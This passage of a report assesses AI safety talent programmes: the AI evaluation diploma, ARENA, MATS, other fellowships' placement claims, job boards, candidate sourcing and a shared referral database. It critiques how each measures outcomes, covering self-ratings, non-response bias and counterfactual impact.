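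The UK AI Security Institute's own vacancies give only weak support for a shortage. In October 2026 it listed eight openings. Four were standing invitations to express interest, which an employer can leave up even when it has no post to fill. The others were for an engineering lead, a workstream lead, a senior software engineer, and a research engineer or scientist to attack and probe models. Only the research post might suit someone who has just finished a course. One month's list is a small sample, but it is consistent with the field-wide shortage of experienced people that employers described to MATS Research.

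The number of qualified applicants per evaluator job would test the claim most directly, but neither employer seems to publish it. Until one does, the most likely reading is that experienced evaluators willing to work on government terms are scarce, and that nobody has shown a shortage of newly trained ones.

### The International Programme on AI Evaluation

The programme first ran from February to May 2026, with more than 600 applicants for 40 fully funded places. Its home page, *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*, lists 150 hours of training: 90 of online lectures, activities and networking, 20 of hands-on courses, and 40 in person during a final week in Valencia. Coefficient Giving paid for the programme. ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network for AI, sponsored it and awarded the diploma, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handled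 administration.

Ten modules cover the following:

- an introduction to AI evaluation
- how language models and other AI systems work
- metrics and experimental method
- benchmarks, leaderboards and competitions
- red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave
- construct-based evaluation, which asks whether a test measures the ability it is named after
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings
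- evaluations of alignment and control
- governance, policy and regulation
- the effects of AI on society

Each module combines teaching with a small project. For the final project, small teams work with a mentor to design and carry out an original evaluation, and the organisers want the results to be publishable. The teams start before the Valencia week and present their progress there. The week also includes workshops on subjects such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

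The organisers think existing training leaves gaps because people confuse different kinds of evaluation. Someone who has learned only to build benchmarks may not recognise when a question needs red-teaming. The syllabus covers more of an evaluator's work than a typical engineering course does, especially the early steps of choosing a question and checking that a test measures the right thing.

The organisers also argue for an academic credential. Graduates receive a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a year's full-time study, and the organisers hope to turn the course into the first master's degree in the subject. They accept that people can do excellent work without a degree, but believe a formal qualification gives evaluators more standing with the people who make decisions about AI.

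The employers MATS Research interviewed relied little on degrees, so they would be hard to persuade of the value of a master's degree in evaluation. The case is stronger for public employers, which often have to justify appointments by formal criteria, and for evaluators whose findings a company disputes before a regulator or a court. A master's degree would also give universities a reason to employ people who teach and study evaluation. But a one-year degree that opened in autumn 2027 would produce its first graduates in 2028, by which time some forecasters expect AI to outperform human researchers.

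Little is public about what the first cohort achieved. Orallo and colleagues described a "30+ cohort" as it reached the final week, which may mean that several of the 40 dropped out or could not travel, or may just be a loose figure. The only published account of an outcome appears to be *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026), by a doctoral student who took part. In Valencia, he presented research from a collaboration with Microsoft Research on how differences in the behaviour of large models affect their reasoning. He writes that the programme gave him a better sense of whether an evaluation measures what its designers intend, which is the skill the course sets out to teach and one that a doctoral student can use straight away. But he was already researching AI systems, and participants who write accounts for their university's news page are unlikely to have been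 disappointed by the programme.

The organisers could fill much of this gap with little effort. They know how many people finished, and they could publish the capstone projects and ask graduates a year later whether they design or commission evaluations. The first cohort will be a year past graduation in May 2027.

### ARENA 8.0

ARENA is a full-time engineering bootcamp in London that teaches the technical skills used in AI safety, and its course includes evaluation. Coefficient Giving also supports it. ARENA published a detailed report on its eighth round, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. ARENA used a coding test and an interview to select participants, and favoured people likely to work on safety rather than on AI development in general. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs,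 independent research or other fellowships.

Participants studied one subject a week for the first four weeks and worked on projects in the fifth. In the evaluation week, they learned to model threats, generate test questions with a language model, build AI agents and use Inspect, the UK institute's software for running evaluations. They rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course, and guessed how long it would have taken them to reach the same level alone.

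| Taught week | Rating before | Rating after | Weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluating language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

ARENA says that learning the whole course alone would take 9.6 weeks, and compares this with the five weeks the programme lasts. The 9.6 is the sum of the four figures in the last column, so it leaves out the project week. Participants' estimates therefore imply that they learned about 2.4 times as fast during the four weeks of teaching as they would have alone.

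Evaluation does not fit this pattern, as it had the largest rise in self-rated skill but by far the smallest saving in time, about two days. Both may be true, since a person can learn a lot in a week from material that is also easy to learn alone. Participants found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and got less immediate feedback on their work. Only one of the 26 chose evaluation as the best part of the course. This evidence suggests that someone who wants only to learn evaluation gains rather little from ARENA's teaching, though several participants who criticised the week still wanted to keep it.

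The time estimates may understate the course's benefit to people who would never have studied alone. One participant said its main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without the five weeks in London, that person would have learned very little, and this difference can't be measured in weeks. Participants also rated working in a shared AI safety office at 9.4 out of 10. When ARENA asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 named personal connections and 18 named technical skills. Connections could matter as much as skills for getting hired, because employers rely heavily on recommendations.

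The job results are modest so far. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. ARENA may have prepared them to do those jobs better, but it did not get them hired. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, and two of them said theirs came about through attending ARENA. The report calls those two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had a job yet. Of the rest, eight were applying for jobs in the field, five planned to, and one was heading for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. The report came out too soon after the course to show how those applications ended.

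### What self-ratings can show

The rise in ratings is reasonable evidence that at least some participants learned something. All 26 people who finished answered both surveys, so the averages include any who were unhappy with the course and omit only the person who left early. Very few people would learn to build reinforcement-learning agents in five weeks without deliberate study. Self-ratings also help teachers run a course, because a week with no rise can alert them to a problem.

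A rise from 3.7 to 7.3 is much harder to interpret. A person's self-rating depends on both their skill and the standard they have in mind, and a course changes both. Someone who has never built an evaluation may think it easy and score themselves 5, then learn how much can go wrong and score themselves 5 again, even though they have improved a lot. Someone else may come out overconfident after a week of exercises that supplied most of the code.

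ARENA's results show how participants' ratings of themselves can change independently of their skill. This round's participants rated themselves lower at the start than the previous round's did, even though they were more senior academically and had come through a more competitive selection. ARENA thought this was because doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they did not know. That explanation is sensible, but it means that growing confidence can just as easily raise ratings by the end of a course without any gain in skill.

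ARENA tried to correct for this by asking participants, after the course, how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought their ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high. The check is worthwhile because it can identify people who know their standard has changed. But people who misjudge their present ability will not notice, since they would use the same faulty judgement to assess the past.

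Participants' confidence in designing evaluations rose from 5.0 to 8.1 out of 10, but some of them asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. This feedback raises a more specific doubt about the scores, because a person who cannot tell a strong evaluation from a weak one is not an 8 out of 10 at designing them. The most natural explanation is that participants learned to build a working test and rated themselves on that. Employers would find it harder to check whether participants can build a test that gives trustworthy results.

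### A better test of competence

A programme could test whether its course teaches people to design evaluations by comparing people who have taken it with people who haven't. Each person would get the same brief, such as testing whether a particular model disobeys more when unsupervised, along with access to the model, a fixed computing budget and two days. They would hand in their code, logs and a two-page report. Two experienced evaluators would then grade each entry separately, with names removed and without knowing who had taken the course.

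The untrained group should be people who have won places on a later round, ideally with a lottery deciding who goes first. They have passed the same selection as the trained group, whereas rejected applicants would probably do worse even if the course taught nothing. The organisers would have to pay both groups, or the untrained group would have little reason to try hard.

The principles that the government institutes agreed on provide most of a marking scheme. Graders could check whether the report states its purpose, whether the author read the model's transcripts for faults, whether the comparison is fair, whether the stated uncertainty is right and whether an official could follow the main finding. Where experts still disagree, for instance on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would follow, the scheme should not penalise either choice. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation"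 Digest* (2026) describes a project that is consulting evaluators, academics, companies and policymakers to try to establish agreed practices, and the project's results could improve the scheme.

This kind of marking favours people who have learned to write reports that graders like, and a course can teach that without making anyone better at finding the truth. Organisers can guard against this by testing participants on models whose behaviour is already known. They could train one model to disobey in 10% of unsupervised cases and another to behave the same whether supervised or not, then give each participant one of them without saying which. A participant who reports a large effect of supervision in the second model would fail, even if the report is well written.

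One round of a course the size of ARENA would detect only a large effect. With 26 trained and 26 untrained people, the smallest difference that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

2.8 × √(2/26) ≈ 0.78 standard deviations

An effect of that size would put the average trained person above roughly 78% of the untrained group. Combining three rounds gives 78 people in each group and lowers the threshold to about 0.45 standard deviations. A good five-week course might well have an effect that large on the skills it teaches directly, but a single week on evaluation might not.

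Grading takes the most time. If each entry takes an hour, two graders need 104 hours between them to mark one round, and experienced evaluators are the people the field can least spare. A programme could begin with an exercise that takes less of their time because a computer can mark most of it. The organisers would put ten faults into a benchmark, such as an instruction that points to the wrong file or an automated grader that rejects correct answers, and count how many each participant finds.

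Such an exercise should also include AI working alone. Orallo and colleagues describe BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for these faults and caught some that expert reviewers had missed, for less than $15 a run. Designing tests was harder to automate when they wrote in May 2026. In one study they cite, coding models asked to evaluate AI agents produced tests that ran successfully only 30% of the time, though models have improved a good deal since. Participants should be free to use AI, as they would at work, and course organisers have to show that graduates using AI do better than AI alone.

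## Research fellowships and courses: how they work and what they report

Most fellowships train several kinds of researcher, including evaluators, and have less of a syllabus than ARENA. Fellows learn mainly by working on a project supervised by an experienced researcher. MATS has published more than most programmes about how it selects fellows and what they do afterwards, so it is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

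### From application to job

Applicants for MATS's summer 2026 round spend an hour or two on a form in December or January. MATS (2026) told them to expect reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews until March, decisions by early April and a start in June, more than four months after the application deadline.

She is one of 2,203 applicants. MATS used a language model to screen the forms, which removed about a tenth of them, and used it again to grade the rest. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the formula for people applying to do experimental research:

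score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS graded applicants on research, technical skills and soft skills. Before combining the grades into a weighted score, it multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects directly, by 0.85 if it was close and by 0.6 if it was distant. For example, a hypothetical applicant with 6 out of 10 for research, 9 for technical skills and 8 for soft skills would score 7.35 with directly relevant experience but 6.15 with distant experience. MATS tells applicants that it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, but this rule makes such people harder to find.

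The grading left 804 applicants, who then chose the mentors they wanted to work with. Mentors invited 519 of them to a further test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of everyone who applied, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Mentors therefore make the final choice, and because MATS does not pay them, it can hardly ask them to supervise people they do not want.

In the winter 2027 round, fellows receive $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and fellows in other subjects can spend up to $8,000. Someone studying alone could rarely afford experiments on that scale.

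In the first weeks Nadia and her mentor agree on a project small enough to finish. They might narrow her question about unsupervised models to one kind of instruction. She writes a research plan, and at the end of the fellowship she presents a poster to others in the field. A research manager employed by MATS checks on her progress, helps when the project stalls and can advise her on job applications. Mentors differ in how much time they give, so for some fellows the research manager provides much of the routine support.

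About three-quarters of fellows then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and on how reviewers grade the fellow's anonymised plan and poster. A typical fellow therefore spends 9 to 15 months in the programme. The extra time partly answers employers who told MATS Research that three months is too short to tell whether someone can work independently. By the end, Nadia's mentor has watched her work for a year and can write the kind of reference those employers trust.

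### Teaching, screening, speed and introductions

A fellowship can help the field by teaching people, screening them for employers, bringing them into the field sooner, and introducing people who go on to start organisations together. A placement rate combines all four effects, although a programme might be good at one and poor at the others.

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 round told MATS that they faced fewer obstacles to a career at the end than at the start. The largest improvements were in access to mentors and collaborators and in experience with a particular line of research. However, more than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle, and funding was more of a problem than before. These self-reports have the same weakness as ARENA's skill ratings, but fellows are good judges of whether they now know any collaborators.

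Screening has value even if a fellow learns nothing. An employer with hundreds of applications can start with the people whom MATS and a mentor have already chosen. How much this helps depends on how well their selection predicts good work. In an internal analysis, MATS (2026) found that application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but in three cohorts they were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings of the fellows' work.

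Those results make selection look worse than it is. Only people who were admitted have ratings, and among people who can all code well, small differences in coding ability may not matter. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. Even so, an employer should put more weight on the mentor's reference than on admission.

MATS staff describe speed as the programme's main aim. To measure it, a programme would record how long each fellow took to find a first job and compare that with the time taken by similar people who did not attend.

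Introductions are harder to plan for and may matter most. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. He said founders need to know and trust one another, and MATS let them see each other's research for months before they committed to anything. He describes a specific way the programme made the difference, though a founder's opinion is not proof. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation with roots in MATS, gives the programme less credit. He thinks something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

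In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni which of the programme's benefits had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 named skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS staff. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. Skills were the most common single answer, but the CV, connections and references together got 75 mentions.

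### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

The best-known figures on a fellowship's results come from an older survey, which MATS sent to alumni of its first four programmes in the first half of 2024. Those programmes ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%.

Of the alumni who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS added the two groups together and reported that 78% were working on alignment. Whether independent research counts as success depends on the person. Some alumni had a grant and a project they believed in, but one had been applying for safety jobs "for years" and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

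Only one respondent worked on making AI more capable. MATS disclosed in a correction that two more alumni who did such work had replied too late to be included in the statistics.

The same share, 78%, said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so this 78% must be a share of the roughly 49 people who had. The most common type of publication was a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Some alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

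Combining "possibly" and "probably" hides how much credit alumni gave the programme, because the two answers are very different. If everyone in the 78% meant a one-in-four chance that the work depended on MATS, the programme was responsible for about 20% of the publications. If everyone meant three in four, it was responsible for about 59%. Neither figure accounts for what else these people would have written without MATS.

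MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. People willing to do three months of unpaid research are unusually determined, and many of them might have entered the field another way. If so, the share of alumni who work on alignment partly reflects whom MATS selected, and would have been high even if the programme had done little for them.

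However, these alumni said only that they would have attended MATS unpaid, which does not show that they would have managed without the programme. An unpaid place would still have come with a mentor, an office and a group of peers, and 82% of respondents considered their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The answer is better evidence about the stipend, which did not determine whether about 30% of fellows came. The other 70% either needed it or would have had to think harder about attending.

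A few respondents thought MATS had harmed their prospects. One believed they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another left feeling that they did not belong in AI safety and became less involved. People with experiences like these have less reason to answer a survey from the programme.

### People who do not reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. The MATS survey illustrates how large it can be. Suppose that 46% of a programme's alumni reply and 78% of those have succeeded. If nobody who stayed silent succeeded, the success rate for all alumni is

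0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 36%

If everyone who stayed silent succeeded, it is

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 1 ≈ 90%

Neither extreme is likely. If the silent alumni succeeded half as often as those who replied, the rate would be about 57%.

The gap between the two extremes always equals the share who did not reply, here 54 percentage points. Surveying more people narrows the gap only if a larger proportion of them answer. A smaller share of alumni probably answered MATS's 2025 survey. MATS had supported over 500 researchers by January 2026, so its 123 respondents may have been only about a quarter of all alumni. MATS warns that they were mostly the engaged and successful ones, and advises treating the results as an upper bound.

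MATS reports how many people replied to its 2024 survey, but a 2026 audit of 17 talent programmes found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. Programmes can avoid much of the problem of missing replies by looking up their alumni, most of whom list their jobs publicly. MATS said in 2024 that it had begun tracing where each of its alumni worked.

### MATS's latest figures

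In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni. It said that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. Earlier that year, it had reported a figure of 80% for those who graduated before 2025.

The rate may have dropped because the newer figure includes the 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find a job. If they make up a third of the group and the rate for earlier graduates is still 80%, about 65% of the 2025 graduates were working in the field. Earlier graduates gradually leaving the field would produce the same drop. MATS could distinguish between these explanations by publishing a rate for each cohort at the same interval after graduation.

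MATS also does not define "working in AI safety/security". A fellow who finished the main programme in August 2025 and won a 12-month extension could still have been receiving MATS funding a year later. If such fellows count, the 75% includes people whom MATS itself is funding. The definition of a founder has changed too. In January 2026 the 10% were alumni who had founded organisations "or research teams", and by August they were founders of active startups.

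The 2024 survey is still the most detailed public evidence on what MATS alumni think the programme changed, though MATS was working on an updated impact analysis in 2026. The survey describes people who attended when the field was much smaller and admission was far easier. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so recent fellows were probably closer to getting a job before they arrived.

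### What other programmes report

Programmes that report a success rate differ widely in what they offer. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four for 13 weeks, and each team writes a research paper with a supervisor. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* describes an eight-week reading group on AI policy followed by a week in Brussels. Some fellows then get a paid six-month placement in a think tank or public body. BlueDot Impact's courses take 25 to 40 hours each. Kairos has counted people who went through any of its programmes, which include part-time research projects and support for student organisers.

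For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and Talos, and tried to work out what they did next.

| Source | Result | Out of whom | What counted as success | Follow-up period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 alumni who replied | Job, internship or independent research on alignment | Roughly six months to over two years |
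| MATS, August 2026 | 75% | Alumni who graduated before 2026; number missing | "Working in AI safety/security" | At least seven months; otherwise varies |
| Kairos | About 80 people | Missing | Full-time role at a core AI safety organisation | Missing |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | Graduates; number missing | "Impactful roles"; definition missing | Six months |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts; number missing | Having "gone on to work in AI safety/security" | Missing |
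| Talos Network | 70% (58 people) | 83 alumni, 2022 to 2025 | Roles "directly contributing" to AI policy and safety | Varies; no fixed period |
| Clay | About 80% | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Working in AI safety, in Clay's judgement | Varies; no fixed period |

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the programmes, which admit different kinds of people. LASR Labs looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, while BlueDot teaches many people who are new to the subject. If a fellowship reported 90%, but 85% of its participants would have found such work anyway, it would add 5 people to the field for every 100 it admitted. A course that reported 25%, when 10% would have found such work anyway, would add 15. A programme can also raise its success rate while doing less good, by admitting only people whom employers are about to hire.

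LASR Labs gives its 90% figure in an advertisement for applicants, without a date or the number of alumni. The advertisement mentions alumni who do safety research as part of a doctorate, some of whom may already have been heading for one. The participants' publications are easier to check. They had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of the leading venues in machine learning, and won a best-paper award at a workshop of another leading conference. The NeurIPS reviewers had no stake in the programme's success, so their acceptance of the papers is decent evidence that some teams did competent research, though the supervisors deserve part of the credit.

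Talos is the only one of these organisations to give both a numerator and a denominator for its placement rate, and its 70% is based on 83 people. But Talos pays for its fellows' placements, at about €20,000 for six months, and does not say whether it counts fellows in these placements as having moved into AI policy. Counting them would treat the programme's own spending as a result. Talos published the figure in an appeal for donations, where one reader asked whether its fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people employers would otherwise have hired, which a placement rate does not show.

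Clay's figure covers the most fellowships but is also the roughest. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and was, by his own account, "eyeballing it", with some help from AI tools. Some of the profiles belonged to people still on a fellowship. The dataset also leaves out anyone who did not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The last two problems probably push the 80% upwards, while the loose definition might push it either way.

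The dataset is more useful for tracing how people move between programmes, although it misses some fellowships that people leave off their profiles. Clay found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so more than one programme could count them as a placement. About 7% of MATS fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20% of ERA fellows, which suggests that ERA is often an earlier step. Clay also estimated that about 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

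Kairos's method is better than a survey in that it did not depend on replies. Staff used an AI agent to search for what past participants were doing, checked each match by hand to remove errors, and kept only people at organisations they considered committed to AI safety. The check could not recover people the agent had missed, so the count of about 80 is probably too low.

Kairos did not publish the number of people it searched for. If 400 people had gone through its programmes, the 80 would be 20% of them, compared with 5% if there had been 1,600. Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their jobs mainly to its work, partly because many had attended no other organisation's programme. For those people, this rules out credit for other programmes, but they might still have found the field through friends, reading or the news.

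BlueDot gives a clear six-month follow-up period for its 25% figure, but not a clear account of which graduates it covers or what counts as an "impactful role". BlueDot Impact has trained over 10,000 people. A quarter of them would be 2,500, more than twice the best estimate of the whole field's size in late 2025, so either the rate describes a smaller group of recent graduates or "impactful roles" include many jobs outside AI safety. Someone who finds a job within six months of a 30-hour course was probably close to being employable beforehand, and the course is more likely to have pointed them towards a vacancy than to have taught them the work.

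BlueDot has published a much more informative estimate for an earlier course, its 2022 course on AI alignment. In 2024, 123 of the participants (37%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety, including 18 who had already been doing so when the course began. BlueDot compared the career plans participants described in 2022 with their survey answers two years later, and judged that 20 of the 123, or about 6% of all participants, would not have been in the field without the course. It thought the course had helped the other 85 newcomers find good opportunities or do their jobs better. The estimate depends on what participants said about themselves.

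## Job boards, candidate searches and shared referral databases

Some field-building services only direct people to opportunities, as BlueDot's course did for some of its newcomers. They help by giving job seekers or employers information they lacked, without any teaching.

A job board is a public list of vacancies where job seekers can learn who is hiring. Sourcing means giving an employer a list of suitable, available candidates for a particular vacancy. In a shared referral database, many organisations can look up what others already know about an applicant. Nadia found her job because she saw on the board that a small testing organisation wanted evaluators. Through sourcing, the organisation could have heard of Nadia even if she had never seen the advertisement. From a shared database, it could also have learned what the staff of her fellowship thought of her.

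### A public list of vacancies

80,000 Hours fills its job board by checking the vacancy pages of organisations it knows and taking suggestions from experts and the public. It selects jobs that could help solve a major problem or teach someone the skills to do so later. When staff know the employer and the type of work, they usually spend less than a minute on each job. A job seeker therefore learns from a listing that the job exists and that someone who follows the field thinks it promising. The employer gets more applicants but no information about them. This is little help to an organisation that already has 670 applications for one post.

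The board should be most useful for employers that few people have heard of, since people can easily find a famous company's careers page. But 80,000 Hours says the board may miss jobs at new organisations and covers jobs outside the United States and Britain less well.

Users can sort the list by a score that combines 80,000 Hours' own rating of each job with the number of working days, *d*, since it was published:

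score = 1000 × (rating + 1) / *d*^1.1

By its tenth working day, a job has about 8% of the score it had on its first. An excellent job soon ranks below weaker but newer ones, so users who look only at the top of the list see mostly recent jobs.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies, and users clicked on them 961,519 times. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the board during 2024. That is one known placement for every 39 vacancies, or about every 6,800 clicks. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because some placements are reported late and many are never reported. That upper estimate of 426 placements would mean one for every 13 vacancies, or about every 2,300 clicks.

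These ratios do not give a job seeker's chance of success, because one person may click on dozens of jobs before applying for any. The 142 also include some volunteer projects and grants, and the figures cover every problem that 80,000 Hours worked on in 2024. The board has since narrowed its coverage of other problems, and 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that about 88% of users since the 2025 change in strategy had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs. Figures for 2026 would therefore be more informative about AI safety than the 2024 figures.

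Even a complete count of placements would overstate the board's effect, because some of these people would have found the same vacancy on the employer's website or heard about it from a friend. If a quarter of them would otherwise have missed it, the board would have made the difference for about 36 of the 142 people, or about 107 of the 426. 80,000 Hours could replace this invented quarter with a real figure by asking each person where else they had seen the job. Even if the figure were low, the board might still be worth running, since it needs few staff. Over two years, 80,000 Hours more than halved the time its main staff spent on the board while clicks doubled.

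### Searches for one employer

80,000 Hours also runs the field's best-documented sourcing service, which it sometimes calls headhunting. It started the service in 2018 and paused it in January 2021, when early data suggested that sourcing was less cost-effective than its one-to-one careers advice. It also felt it was running too many programmes. When it restarted the service in 2023, it knew more candidates and there were more jobs to fill, particularly in AI safety, policy and security. It also now expected transformative AI sooner, which favoured programmes with quick effects.

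An employer that wants 80,000 Hours to suggest candidates fills in a form describing the person it needs. Since April 2025 a language model has drawn up a list of candidates from 80,000 Hours' database, and a member of staff checks the list before sending it, usually within two working days. 80,000 Hours does not try to persuade candidates to apply or help the employer assess them. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time and can now take as little as five minutes, though 80,000 Hours was unsure in 2025 whether the automated lists were as good as the old ones.

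Between 2023 and its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference to whom the employer found, or about one for every 20 searches. More than half of the searches took place in 2025 (it did 98 in 2023 and 129 in 2024), and many of the employers in the 2025 searches had probably not finished hiring. If all 24 placements came from the 227 earlier searches, the rate was closer to one in nine. 80,000 Hours also relies on employers to report what happened, so it may have missed some placements.

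For 15 of these cases, all recorded in 2025, 80,000 Hours explains that it judged the search to have mattered because the employer had not been considering the person and the person had not applied by another route. This is a much stronger test than counting hires. A list of 30 good candidates, about the average length in 2024, will often include someone who has already applied. If the employer then hires that person, a simple count includes a hire that would have happened without the search. The test is also easier to apply reliably than most tests of what would have happened otherwise. An employer can check its records for an earlier application, whereas a fellow asked whether they would have found a job without the fellowship has to guess.

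80,000 Hours describes the 15 as jobs that would probably have gone unfilled, but the test shows only that the employer would probably not have found this candidate. The employer might have hired its second choice instead. To find out, 80,000 Hours would also have to ask who the second choice was and whether the employer would have made that person an offer. The test also misses some cases where the search decided the outcome, because a recommendation sometimes makes an employer reconsider an applicant it had already found and was about to reject.

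The service has grown since then. De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* in August 2026 that staff had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. The service had "helped place" more than 40 people since 2025. That wording is looser than the test, so the total may include people the employer already knew.

De Santis also reported that roughly half the people employers hired had never been in the database, so no search could have suggested them. A search could have helped with the other half, but some of them will have applied on their own. 80,000 Hours considers the database the biggest constraint on the service and advertised for someone to expand it, partly through partnerships with fellowships.

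### Talent Commons

The staff of fellowships and courses learn a lot about people who are just starting out by reading their applications, interviewing them and often watching them work. Most of this information never reaches employers, or reaches them by chance. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Head of Talent Operations*, Kairos says its own referrals depend on whether someone thinks to ask one of its directors. It thinks that 80,000 Hours covers senior candidates well but that nobody does the same for junior ones. Some organisations do have arrangements for referring their own alumni. In another advertisement, *Talent Program Manager*, the governance research organisation GovAI mentions a referral pipeline that it wants to expand.

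*Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Singh, 2026) describes how organisations share applicants' details. To recruit for a programme called Frame, Singh had to find a contact at an organisation such as BlueDot, ask for its list of applicants who had agreed to have their details shared, search the spreadsheet by hand and export the useful names to another system. Those people then had to apply to Frame and answer many of the same questions again. Singh built a prototype of a shared system over a weekend, and a reader replied that Kairos was already piloting something very similar.

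Talent Commons is a shared database that covers consenting job applicants as well as people who have taken part in programmes. Kairos was testing it in 2026 with several field-building organisations in the United States and expected to add many more. Candidates can see everything on their profile, add to it, or leave at any time. Staff at partner organisations can search the database once they have signed an agreement. *Contract Software Engineer*, Kairos' advertisement for someone to build the database, asked for strict controls on who can see what and a log of every access. The advertisement named MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Constellation as examples of the organisations the database was meant to serve.

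The database could help other programmes find good applicants whom one programme had no room for. In summer 2026, MATS had 63 people on its waiting list whom mentors had been willing to rank. If Talent Commons recorded this, another fellowship could invite them without starting from scratch. Kairos also hopes to build a common application form on the database and use it to track what programmes achieve. A shared record could show that Nadia's four programmes were all claiming the same evaluator, which readers cannot see from the programmes' separate reports.

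Kairos acknowledges that mishandled career data can do real damage. A leak could reveal to a person's employer that they want to leave, or expose an interviewer's candid opinion. Consent also protects people less as the database becomes the standard place to look for candidates, which is Kairos's aim. Anyone who opts out will then miss opportunities, and an applicant to a fellowship that takes one person in 20 may worry that refusing looks uncooperative.

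A subtler danger is that one organisation's judgement could follow a candidate everywhere. Suppose that a good candidate applies to five programmes, each of which has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the programmes judge independently, the chance that all five get it wrong is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

or about one in 400. If the other four simply adopt the first programme's view, the chance is 30%. Real programmes fall somewhere between, because they already read the same CVs and ask the same people for references. But sharing scores would move them towards the worse case, and the scores are not good enough to justify that. In MATS's own analysis, application materials explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

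The risk that partner organisations copy each other's judgements depends on what they enter in the shared database. A record that someone finished a project, with a link to the work and the name of a supervisor willing to talk, lets the next organisation judge the candidate for itself. A bare score or a note of a past rejection encourages it to copy the earlier judgement. Rejections are especially misleading because a programme may turn down a strong applicant when no mentor works on their subject. Old assessments should also expire, because someone who interviewed badly as a student may be very good two years later. Candidates' right to see their profiles helps, but a candidate is in a weak position to dispute an interviewer's opinion if they still hope to join that interviewer's organisation.

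### When one person's job is another person's loss

A job board, candidate search or referral database can get someone a job without adding anyone to the field, if an equally good person would otherwise have had it. Economists call this displacement and have looked for it in ordinary labour markets. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in France, reported in the working paper *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* the following year.

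The French government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Each participant had a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them weekly, look for suitable vacancies and review their search. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, but it received most of this only if the person found a job lasting at least six months and was still in work six months later.

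Crépon and colleagues randomised the offer of this help in two steps. First, they took 235 local labour markets and randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each would get the offer: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. Then they randomly chose which individuals would get it. The first step, which an ordinary trial lacks, let them compare job seekers who were not offered help in areas with the programme to similar job seekers in areas where nobody was offered it. If the programme only moved jobs from some job seekers to others, the first group would do worse than the second.

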